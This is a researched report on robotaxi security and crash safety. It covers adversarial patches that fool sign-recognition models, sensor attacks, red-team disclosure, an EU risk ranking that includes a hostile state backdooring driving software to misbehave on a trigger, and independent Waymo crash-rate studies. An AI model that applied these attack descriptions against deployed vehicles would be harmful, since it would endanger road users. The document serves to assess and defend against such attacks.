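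Effectiveness matters a lot for the second-ranked attack, the patch. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested patches meant to stop four recent car models from popular brands from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. The team couldn't see inside the cars' software, so it designed the patches to fool publicly available sign-recognition models and hoped they would fool the cars too.

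One study tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and public model, and 28 had no effect. The other two hid a stop sign from the same car every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. One of those papers had reported success against a commercial car, but its method failed on all four cars in the study.

The team ran each combination three times. If the runs were independent, three failures would rule out only success rates above about 63%, at 95% confidence. The pattern across 28 combinations is much stronger evidence than the result for any one combination. All the tests took place on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, which gives a car plenty of time to read a sign. The cars had driver assistance, so the results don't show how a robotaxi would react.

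### Why a laboratory result may not carry over

A typical laboratory study shows a perception model a series of images and counts its errors. Wang and colleagues found that a car may need to recognize a sign correctly only once. After a sign had been in view for one second, three of the four car models kept it in memory, and it was still there 60 seconds after the team hid the sign.

If a car has ten independent chances to recognise a stop sign and a patch defeats each one 90% of the time, the chance that the patch hides the sign every time is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the patch works only half the time, that chance is about 0.1%. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the car's memory of signs it had already recognised, the success rates of some attacks dropped from a reported range of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less.

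The same memory makes a fake sign more dangerous. If the car has a 10% chance of classifying the fake as real at each of the ten moments, it has a 65% chance of doing so at least once, and the sign then stays in memory. A developer that tested only for hidden signs could easily mistake the memory for a general defence.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car without it resisted every patch and the car that failed to detect the stop sign had it. Differences between the public models and the cars' own software probably contributed too.

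The rest of the driving system may stop an error caused by a sensor attack before it affects the car's movement. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and countermeasures. An object that an attacker removes from the lidar data may still appear in the camera image, yet researchers had tested only four of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combines sensors. Tracking software can ignore an object that appears for a single frame, and a false object usually has to seem close before the car brakes hard. Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, doesn't predict a path for a parked car, so an attack that relies on such a prediction would fail.

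But the later stages can also make an error worse. Zhang and colleagues describe how a false object some distance away could cause prediction software to predict a collision, and list 12 kinds of attack that earlier research had overlooked. They identified these attack routes largely by expert judgement and tried several in small experiments, so a developer would still need to test them on its own system.

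Weather can also help an attacker. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes an experiment combining an altered stop sign with severe sun glare. The perception system failed to give reliable information in time, and the conditions were far outside its operational design domain (ODD). Testing the altered sign in good light or an ordinary sign in glare would have missed this failure.

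The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the US standards institute NIST, is working with industry on a shared way to study such cases. NCCoE's *Autonomous Vehicle Vision* describes a testbed and a public dataset of difficult and hostile road conditions. The centre wants to measure what perception and motion-forecasting software outputs during an attack and how that output changes the car's decisions. It also plans to use generative AI to look for rare failures. In June 2026 the project was still in its build phase and had not yet released its guidelines for public comment. The dataset should let outsiders test different systems on the same cases, if they can get the software.

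### From private report to retest

When the red team finds a flaw, it rates the severity, often by revisiting the threat analysis. If the analysis assumed an attack would take a month and the team carried it out in two days, the feasibility score was wrong. Breier and Hou propose a stricter rule for hardware, under which a design gets no credit for resisting an attack until there is evidence that it does.

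The team then reports the flaw privately, with enough detail for engineers to reproduce it. An independent researcher can do the same through coordinated disclosure, which gives the maker time to prepare a repair before the public learns about the flaw. This protects people driving affected cars, but it can also keep them uninformed. Wang and colleagues told the manufacturer about the stop-sign failure. Under an agreement with the companies, they published a list of five car models and said only that they had tested four of them, so an owner of one of the five can't tell whether that car is the one that misses stop signs.

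After the repair, the team repeats its attack and then tries variations. A small code change that makes the car check the sender may be enough to stop a forged message. Attacks on perception are harder to fix, because if the developer retrains the software to resist one misleading pattern, another may still fool it. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied such attacks on image classifiers for over a decade with little progress on preventing them. They recommend recording the general weakness separately from each working attack, so that marking an attack as fixed doesn't hide the weakness. They also warn that disclosure may take longer when no complete repair exists.

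Outside researchers need some protection before they start. A contest like Pwn2Own gives them lawful access to its targets. Elsewhere, a well-meaning researcher who breaks into a car's software may worry about being sued or prosecuted. A company can reduce that fear by publishing what outsiders may test and promising not to sue anyone who follows the rules. Anonymous reporting also helps, though few of the AI reporting channels that Longpre and colleagues compared allow it. These measures don't give researchers a robotaxi to test. Wang and colleagues could borrow or rent their cars, but tampering with a driverless taxi on a public street would put other people at risk.

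### How many flaws are left?

A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but flaws may remain even after many attacks fail. Comparing the flaws two teams find can sometimes give a rough estimate of how many are left.

When two teams test the same vehicle, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds ten flaws in the vehicle's network, another finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total, because eight is 40% of 20. The teams found 14 different flaws between them, so about six are left. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

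The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. But both teams probably find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. At Pwn2Own, seven of the 13 last-day attempts that Childs describes included a flaw that was already known or that another team had already used. Easy flaws in those devices may have been running out, but these repeats are little evidence of how many hard ones remained.

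Counting works even less well for perception, where an endless number of patterns may exploit the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues recommend designing systems that don't depend on the AI model being perfectly secure. A red team can test whether a car meets this recommendation by assuming the attack on perception has worked. The team feeds the car a false object, or removes a real one from the camera data, and checks whether the other sensors and the planning software still keep the car from hitting anything.

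## How do governments and industry assess threats together?

In a joint threat assessment, governments and industry combine what they know to rank the possible attacks on a robotaxi. A hired red team can find out what an attacker could do, but it rarely knows who would want to do it. Police and intelligence services know more about hostile groups and foreign states, but much less about how a robotaxi receives its software. European governments published a detailed threat assessment in February 2026, though it is unclear how much the car industry influenced it.

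### What each side brings

In a city where all the robotaxis take their updates from one server, the operator knows which commands the server can send, how many cars would install a bad update before anyone stopped it, and whether those cars could still pull over safely. The government may know that a foreign intelligence service has been approaching engineers at such companies. The operator's knowledge mostly helps estimate how much harm an attack would do, while the government's mostly helps estimate how likely an attack is.

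Government agencies and car companies cannot share everything they know. An agency that passes on a warning may expose its source, and most engineers at a car company have no security clearance. The company has trade secrets to protect and may not want to give a list of its weaknesses to a government that also regulates it. The agency can still describe an attacker's capabilities without revealing how it knows about them, and the company can explain what happens when a component fails without sharing the code. This requires some trust, which may be absent if the government suspects the company or a foreign state that has power over it.

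Government and industry can also rehearse their response to an attack. In a tabletop exercise, managers, police and regulators talk through an invented emergency, such as robotaxis in three cities suddenly stopping after an update. They may discover that nobody on duty at night has the authority to halt the update. Because the exercise is only a discussion, it can't show whether the attack would work. To find that out, a red team has to attack a real car or server on terms both sides have agreed.

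### How the EU ranked 107 risks

The European assessment is the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026). The group consists of representatives of the EU's member states, the European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It dated the assessment January 30, 2026. The European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026) records that the assessment was published on February 13, alongside general guidance on the security of technology supply chains. The assessment is advisory. It covers cars, vans, trucks and buses that are connected, automated or both, including ordinary cars with an internet connection and robotaxis.

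Member states first asked national experts to identify risks. The same experts then assigned each risk an impact category and a likelihood category, and gave their reasons. Finally, delegates from the member states discussed the results at a workshop and in long follow-up talks, and agreed on conclusions and recommendations.

On the public evidence, governments carried out this assessment, with an unknown amount of help from industry. The experts came from "various sectors," which could include car companies, but the NIS Cooperation Group names no company or trade association as a participant. EU law requires the Commission to consult stakeholders "where necessary" when it chooses which products to assess. The group recommends that member states share the findings with private companies, which suggests that industry's role was mostly to receive them.

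The experts found 107 risks. Of these, 14 scored "critical" for impact and "medium" for likelihood, the highest combination any risk received.

| Group of risks | Number | Top risks |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | 9 | Fooling the software with misleading inputs; a hostile state tampering with its training; reaching it through another vehicle system |
| Vehicle controls and battery | 14 | Disrupting the car through its radio links; making the battery overheat and burn; manipulating the control units |
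| Communications | 25 | Using the car's connections to reach its other systems |
| Sensors | 12 | Using the sensors to reach other systems; using other systems to reach the sensors |
| Charging | 8 | Overcharging the battery until it overheats or explodes |
| Cloud and back-end systems | 19 | A hidden backdoor in widely used open-source code; a malicious update |
| High-risk suppliers | 18 | A hostile state pressuring a carmaker; a hostile state pressuring a major parts supplier |

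The seven groups contain 105 risks, and the assessment doesn't assign the other two to any group. The number of risks in a group is a poor guide to how dangerous the group is. Communications has the most risks but only one of the top risks, mainly because attackers use it to reach something else.

For some of the 14, the experts had good evidence that an attack is possible. In 2015 Miller and Valasek took control of a car's steering and brakes remotely, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2024 Curry showed that an attacker needed only a number plate to unlock a Kia and start its engine remotely. The evidence on driving software is thinner. Apart from researchers' demonstrations, the group knew of no recorded attack aimed directly at a car's onboard AI, though it added that such an attack would be hard to prove. A "medium" likelihood here means that experts find the attack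 plausible, and it can't be converted into a number of attacks per year.

At least one scoring decision looks wrong. Several risks involve foreign governments obtaining data that cars collect, such as images of military sites. The experts gave these risks a lower impact score because such data collection is already happening, but that is a reason to raise the likelihood score and doesn't affect how much harm the data could do. Some of these risks might have ranked higher if the experts had judged impact separately from likelihood.

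### When a foreign government leans on a carmaker

In one of the top risks, RS_17, a hostile state with legal or political power over a carmaker orders it to hide malicious software or hardware in its vehicles, or to send out malicious software later in an update. The company obeys, and the state can then manipulate a whole fleet at once. In a second top risk, the state pressures a parts supplier instead. In a third, the state interferes with the training of the driving software so that it misbehaves only abroad, in a particular situation or on a particular command. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, since a car could pass all 783 of the Michigan group's test cases if none of them included the trigger.

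The NIS Cooperation Group has solid evidence that carmakers can access their vehicles remotely. Many offer to immobilise a stolen car. In 2022 a tractor manufacturer disabled machines that Russian forces had taken from Ukraine. In 2025 the Norwegian public transport company Ruter tested electric buses and found an undisclosed function that would let the manufacturer stop a bus or make it unusable.

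The group gives no example of a government forcing a carmaker to use this access to cause harm. It describes such an event as "not highly likely" and calls it a black swan, a rare event with enormous consequences. The case for acting therefore depends on the size of the possible harm and on laws that would let a state compel a company to help. That seems a reasonable basis for precautions, but the group has stronger evidence for ordinary hacking.

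Type approval, the government check on a vehicle design before sale, offers little protection against this risk. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity threats, and UN Regulation 156 requires them to deliver updates securely. By the group's count, the existing rules address ten of the 14 top risks if manufacturers implement them properly. A car that meets these rules should reject an update from anyone other than its manufacturer, because it can verify where the update came from. But a manufacturer acting under pressure would approve the malicious update itself, and the car would install it. Manufacturers also check the content of their own updates, so no outsider would review the update before it was sent to the fleet.

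Fear of lawsuits and lost customers normally deters a company from sabotaging its own cars, but it may not deter a company that faces worse consequences from its own government. The group adds that type-approval bodies lack the resources to deal with organised, state-backed attacks, and that lawmakers designed the approval system mainly for traffic safety.

Of the four top risks that the existing rules don't address, three involve hostile states and one involves charging. A separate cybersecurity law covers charging operators, but compliance looks patchy. The group cites a study of 235 public fast chargers in four European countries, which found that only 12% of the chargers used a standard form of encryption.

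The main measure recommended for RS_17 is to reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers. The group asks the Commission and member states to start with driving software, communications and any vehicle controls that accept remote updates. It also wants every member state to have the power to restrict or exclude such suppliers. The NIS Cooperation Group's *ICT Supply Chain Security Toolbox* (2026) gives the same advice for technology in general and encourages buying from several vendors.

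Buying from several vendors limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. A single malicious update could stop all 1,000 of a city's robotaxis if they come from one company, or 500 if they come equally from two. The benefit disappears if both companies use the same compromised part. Excluding a supplier is more drastic and may punish a company that has done nothing wrong. None of the group's 16 recommendations is for outsiders to inspect updates, even though its experts had pointed out that manufacturers check their own. Inspection would be difficult, particularly for a retrained neural network, but it would apply to every supplier and wouldn't require guessing which government might turn hostile.

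### What has happened since

The most important legal step was the revised Cybersecurity Act, which the Commission proposed on January 20, 2026. According to the law firm Philip Lee, it would let the Commission prohibit components from high-risk suppliers and leave national authorities to enforce the decision. The firm worries that decisions about who may supply a country's critical infrastructure are moving to EU bodies. The Commission was also involved in the assessment, but the proposal can't have been a response to it because the assessment is dated ten days later.

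In November, 14 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to have ENISA assess the threat from cars made by the Chinese company BYD. They also asked whether the Commission would exclude BYD from public purchasing (AsiaOne, *EU lawmakers push for bloc to assess security threat from BYD cars*, 2026). BYD replied that nobody can remotely access its European data from China, but this does not address control of the vehicle, which is the subject of RS_17.

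Euronews' *'Kill switch', diversification, connected cars* (2026) reported on December 8 that the Commission would present security rules for connected cars the next day, as part of a trade package. The rules would change type approval itself. According to China Money Network's *EU Targets China Dependencies With New Trade and Economic Security Package* (2026), the Commission planned to block remote access to vehicles and components from any jurisdiction where nobody can verify or halt that access, and to name those jurisdictions later. This fits RS_17 closely, because it targets the route by which a coerced carmaker would reach its cars. It would do less about malicious code that was already in the car when it was sold and needed no outside signal.

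The same plan includes an automatic "flight mode," in which connected cars would stop collecting data about their surroundings near sensitive sites. A human driver could keep driving in this mode, but an automated driving system (ADS) needs that data to drive. The rule would have to let the car sense the road while forbidding it to store or transmit the data, or developers would have to exclude these areas from the operational design domain (ODD). A ban on transmission could also interfere with remote assistance, because the agents may need to see live images from the car.

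The United States has also moved towards excluding suppliers. It already restricts Chinese hardware and software in connected vehicles. Yu (2026) reports in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* that proposed legislation would add limits on ownership, which could affect carmakers headquartered outside China.

### CISA's guidance for American fleets

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, takes a different approach. The EU's experts ranked risks for a whole market, whereas CISA's *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Security Guide* gives each company a way to work through its own. It breaks an attack into four parts:

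- The attack vector is the attacker's way in.
- The target is the system the attacker wants to exploit.
- The consequence is the harm to that system.
- The outcome is what then happens in the real world.

CISA applies the categories to six scenarios. Three threaten a whole organisation: malware on its network, an insider at a supplier who tampers with circuit boards, and a criminal who disables a fleet through its anti-theft system. The other three concern individual vehicles. An attacker might steal a car by intercepting its keyless entry signal, alter a stop sign with paint and stickers, or plug into a car's diagnostic port to take remote control and drive it into a crowd.

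The categories require a company to trace an attack to its effects on the street, which a list of software flaws would not do. But CISA doesn't score the scenarios, so the company still has to decide which matter most. It can ask for help from CISA's advisers, who assist with vulnerability assessments. A company can show them its system and learn from them about threats elsewhere. This is closer to joint work than anything the EU group describes, although the guide gives no results from such visits. The guide is also dated, since it takes its count of more than 80 companies testing automated vehicles from a January 2021 report and treats driverless vehicles as uncommon.

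### Advice about exercises, and a real test

CISA recommends that companies train their staff and hold exercises. The NIS Cooperation Group wants the Commission to use the risks it identified when preparing cybersecurity exercises. The law firm Osborne Clarke suggests in *Cybersecurity in the connected and autonomous vehicle supply chain* (2026) that companies plan for a cloud failure that affects control of a fleet, or for a compromised mobility app, and agree in advance who would do what. This advice is sensible, but none of it describes an exercise that took place, so it isn't evidence that anyone is prepared.

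Ruter tested its actual buses and found that a particular vehicle contained a function Ruter hadn't known about, which no workshop could have established. Ruter did this as a buyer, not in a joint exercise with government, but a government and a robotaxi operator could do something similar for RS_17. They might first discuss who could disconnect the fleet from the manufacturer's servers and how long that would take, then disconnect one car on a closed track to see whether it still parks safely. If it doesn't, cutting off the manufacturer in a real emergency could strand the fleet in traffic, which may be what the attacker wanted.

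### Fifty bookings at once

Some misuse requires no hacking. In 2025 people in San Francisco coordinated to order about fifty Waymo cars at once, using the service as any passenger might. If each waiting car takes up seven metres of road, fifty would form a queue 350 metres long, which could keep a fire engine out of a narrow street.

CISA's categories can describe this, as a comparison with its own fleet scenario shows.

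| Part of the attack | CISA's disabled fleet | Coordinated bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | False credentials for the anti-theft system | Ordinary bookings from many accounts |
| Target | Security systems | The software that sends cars to passengers |
| Consequence | Operators lose access to the cars, or thieves take them | Cars gather in one place and leave other areas short |
| Outcome | The fleet stops working and the company loses money | A blocked street, lost fares, perhaps a delayed ambulance |

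But someone has to think of the bookings first, and CISA's six examples wouldn't prompt them to, because in each one the attacker breaks in, intercepts a signal or tampers with something.

The EU assessment probably wouldn't have flagged mass ordering either. It focused on malicious acts, and a prank may not count as one. Even if an expert had suggested the scenario, a traffic jam is unlikely to have scored "critical" for impact. Osborne Clarke mentions attacks on fleet management and mobility platforms among the EU's scenarios. These are closer to mass ordering, but a customer with a valid account isn't attacking the platform in the usual sense. The scoring grid in ISO/SAE 21434 has the same weakness with threats of negligible impact. Impact also depends on where and when the cars gather. Fifty cars that would be a nuisance on a quiet street could cause deaths outside a hospital during an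 evacuation.

An assessor could catch this kind of misuse by listing everything the service lets a customer do, then asking what would happen if many people did each thing together, or at the worst possible moment. Governments and companies should find this work easy to share because little of it is secret. The operator has the booking records, and the city knows its fire routes and when big concerts end.

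A limit on how many cars may head for one block would stop the prank, but it would also prevent some people leaving a concert from getting a ride. A better rule might depend on whether the street has room and whether the earlier cars have picked anyone up. The company could test such a rule in simulation, or by having fifty employees order cars to an empty car park.

### Who can check the ranking?

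The NIS Cooperation Group describes its 14 top risks and mentions three others, which concern data, by number. The public can't read about the other 90, so outsiders can't tell whether they include mass ordering. The group also keeps its method document internal and doesn't publish the experts' names or individual scores.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full list of plausible attacks on cars already in use would help attackers, and experts may speak more openly if a foreign government can't find out who called it hostile. But the ranking also supports decisions that could shut companies out of a market, and a company can't respond to evidence it hasn't seen. The US military banned BYD vehicles from Kadena Air Base in Japan in October 2026, calling the risk "unacceptable," but AsiaOne reports that it gave no specific concerns. Outsiders can't verify the military's judgement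 or BYD's assurance that China can't access the company's data.

François Kalfon, the French politician behind the BYD questions, based part of his case on a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence. The law is public, so anyone can read it and argue about what it would mean for a carmaker. He also mentioned unspecified measures by Poland, Britain and Israel, which are much harder to assess.

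Publishing an assessment also helps readers catch mistakes in it. In its conclusions, the NIS Cooperation Group cites the wrong risk number for a foreign state interfering with a car's AI, and so appears to list the same risk both as covered by type approval and as a gap in it. It also puts EU imports from China in 2024 at €781 billion for cars and €784 billion for parts. Those figures are almost certainly wrong, since the EU's entire trade deficit with China is about €1 billion a day, or €365 billion a year. Neither mistake undermines the argument about suppliers. Readers could find them only because the group published those pages, and nobody outside the group can check the scores in the same way.

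The group could reveal more without helping an attacker. It could say how many experts took part, which sectors they came from, whether any worked for carmakers with an interest in excluding a competitor, and how far their scores differed. If half the experts rated the likelihood of RS_17 as low and half as high, a rating of "medium" would hide a serious disagreement. Reviewers with security clearance could examine the rest and publish their opinion of it. The next opportunity is the group's review of the toolbox's progress, which Portugal Global's *EU launches new toolbox to strengthen ICT supply chain security* reports will happen after a year. That would be around February 2027.

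## What do independent studies of crash records show?

Anyone can download US crash reports for automated vehicles from NHTSA's website. Researchers outside the companies have used them to study whether driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. So far, they have found that Waymo's cars crash much less often. The difference is much less certain for deaths, and there is too little public data on other companies to conclude much.

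### What a company has to report

NHTSA has collected these reports since 2021 under a Standing General Order, a legal demand addressed to named companies. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company therefore can't avoid reporting a crash because the system switched itself off just before impact. It must also report a crash it has only heard alleged, for example in a lawsuit. A late or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

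The company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report. Until June 16, 2025, these included almost any contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Since then, the company has had to report a lesser crash only if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000, its car hit something, or its car was the only vehicle involved.

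The change removes many incidents in which another driver bumped a stationary robotaxi, which NHTSA says rarely helped it find defects. A crash at walking pace is still recorded if the robotaxi hits another car, but usually not if the other car hits the robotaxi. The share of recorded crashes in which the robotaxi did the hitting will therefore rise after June 2025 even if its driving stays the same, which could mislead researchers. Some minor crashes that follow a robotaxi's sudden braking will also no longer be recorded.

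Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the written account of the crash. These are among the items safety researchers most need.

### Why a count of crashes isn't enough

Between July 2021 and the end of 2024, according to IIHS, driverless Waymos had 64 crashes that were at least arguably serious enough for a police report, and driverless Cruises had 41. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. These counts don't show which company was safer, because Cruise may have driven far fewer miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco and found Cruise's rate well above the human benchmark and Waymo's below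 it, though the driverless sample was small.

Even when the mileage is known, it is easy to compare the wrong crash rates. In Waymo's example, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. A fleet that drove as well as people would look more than 70% worse if its rate were compared with 1.9.

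Miles per crash can also be misleading. Suppose one company's cars average 1 million miles between crashes where human drivers average 750,000, and another's average 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000. Both companies' cars go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than human drivers do, but the first company's cars have 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second's have 50% fewer.

This second example comes from the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a 2025 set of recommendations for studies of this kind. It recommends that researchers report crashes per mile and reconcile the different rules under which people and companies report crashes. Staff of both Waymo and IIHS helped write it, so the best-known outside evaluator of Waymo's crash record worked with Waymo's researchers on the guidance for evaluating that record. However, the recommendations are public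 and anyone can check the reasoning.

### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

The fullest independent study is *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 preprint by IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger. They started with every report on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024.

| What remained | Number |
|---|---|
| Records that companies filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Usable crashes on public roads with the automation driving | 736 |
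| Crashes a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes involving a Waymo | 89 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver in the Waymo | 64 |

Many of the records were updates or duplicates. General Motors, for instance, filed its own report for each Cruise incident. The researchers then dropped incidents on private property, incidents in which a person was driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two incidents whose accounts were too incomplete to use.

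The next step, deciding which crashes people would have reported, takes the most judgement. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. So the team read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about it, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. An airbag deployment always counted, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene generally didn't. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and all three discussed the rest. They classified 80 crashes as "yes" and 79 as "maybe", and kept both groups in the analysis.

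The data on human drivers combined police-reported crashes from the same urban areas with Federal Highway Administration estimates of miles driven. The data excluded freeways, where Waymo had no driverless service at the time.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
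| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), so it was probably between 60% and 75% lower. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49 for human drivers.

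The difference between Waymo and human drivers also varies by crash type. Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. Cyclists are the only group for which Waymo's crash rate was higher, at 1.19 times the human rate. That figure is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69.

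### Two crashes in Austin and no deaths anywhere

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but this result contains almost no information because it is based on only two crashes. At the human rate, a fleet driving the same 555,000 miles there would have averaged 1.9 crashes. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. The 95% interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high.

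San Francisco's 35% is firmer but still loose. The same calculation for 25 crashes gives a range of about 4% to 58% lower.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study period, while human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 fatal crash involvements over 222 billion miles. At the human rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would average about 1.1 fatal involvements and have a one-in-three chance of none. By the rule of three, Waymo's record is compatible with a fatal crash rate up to 2.7 times the human rate.

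Waymo has since driven enough miles for the comparison with human drivers to begin to be informative. At the human rate in the IIHS study, drivers would be expected to be involved in about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million driverless miles Waymo had completed by June 2026. Waymo includes deaths in its published category of "serious injury or worse" but doesn't report them separately.

### Waymo's own figures and the insurance claims

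Waymo publishes a running comparison with human drivers on its website. For the miles to June 2026, it reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse (roughly three, against an expected 58). It also reports 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes (nine, against an expected 65), so the IIHS study's poor result for cyclists was probably due to chance.

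*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by Waymo staff, covered 56.7 million miles. It found that Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of 11 crash types.

Insurance claims are another source of evidence. A third-party liability claim comes from someone who says the insured car caused them damage or injury, so it doesn't depend on anybody calling the police. It also comes closer to measuring blame, since a driver who runs into the back of a stopped Waymo will rarely have a claim against it. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo have produced two such studies. In one, covering 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. In the other, covering 25.3 million miles, it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily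 injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) lists the cities in the larger study as San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

| Study | Authors | Data on Waymo | Data on people | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 50 million miles | IIHS staff | Company crash reports to NHTSA; Waymo's mileage | Police reports; federal mileage estimates | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
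| Waymo's website, 271.3 million miles | Waymo staff | The same sources, plus police reports on serious injuries | Police reports, adjusted for unreported injuries and location; public mileage data | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| Insurance claims, 25.3 million miles | Swiss Re and Waymo staff | Waymo's liability claims and mileage | Insurance claims | 88% fewer property and 92% fewer injury claims |

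Only the IIHS study comes from people with no tie to Waymo. The larger claims study has six authors, at least three of whom work at Waymo. The claims evidence is still useful because three quite different ways of counting crashes are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. But all three rely on Waymo's mileage figures, and an error in those would affect every result.

### How much depends on the researchers' judgement?

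Philip Koopman, the safety engineer behind UL 4600, argued in autumn 2026 that claims of robotaxis being safer than people rest on unreliable studies. His objections, some of which have better answers than others, include selective reporting, empty cars, weak human baselines and software that keeps changing.

The IIHS coding is an obvious place to check for problems, because Waymo's result depends entirely on which of its 372 usable driverless crashes are counted.

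| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (the published result) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Estimated number with police involvement | About 83 | 1.66 | 59% lower |
| All of them | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The bottom row isn't a fair test, because it compares every Waymo crash, however minor, with only the human crashes that were reported to police. It does show how much the result depends on the coding. For Waymo to match the human rate, 203 of its crashes would have to count, which means the researchers would have wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 they coded "no". That is hard to believe, since Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

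The third row is based on a check in the study. Company reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the "no" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" ones and 68% of the "yes" ones. Teoh and colleagues suggest that their count may therefore be too high, making the result conservative. But applying those percentages to all 736 crashes gives about 180 with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. The row applies the same percentages to Waymo's driverless crashes, so it is approximate, because the percentages are averages for all companies. Police may also be more likely to come when the car has no driver.

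Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, later had a language model code the accounts, using written rules for deciding which crashes people would report to the police. On a sample matched to IIHS's, the model marked 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would be about 61% below the human rate.

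The companies write the crash accounts, which can omit relevant details. In 46% of the crashes where the report form named a police agency, Jang's model returned "no" because the account never mentioned the police. The same happened in 18% of airbag crashes. The model's output also tended to follow the company's version of events. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way.

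IIHS was partly protected against this because its researchers treated any airbag deployment noted in the data as reportable and also looked at recorded injuries. But nearly all the accounts they used had parts blacked out.

### Half the cars were empty

A human-driven car always has at least one occupant who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS analysis were empty. Six of those 31 crashes involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers. Jang estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone.

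As a rough correction, if the empty Waymos had produced injuries as often as the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 crashes with a known or possible injury instead of 21. Even if every possible injury was real, that would be 0.58 per million miles, still 61% below the human rate. So empty cars probably inflate the 81% figure, but most of the reduction remains after this correction. Empty cars have little effect on the 68% figure, because it counts crashes whether or not anyone was hurt. Waymo makes a similar point about airbags, which go off in its cars with or without a passenger.

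Empty cars also matter because a robotaxi driving to its next customer adds traffic without moving anybody. Waymo replies that its cars would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before crashes rose overall. This understates its case, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars could drive about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. The comparison is less favorable when the passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a train, because the ride then replaces few or no human-driven miles.

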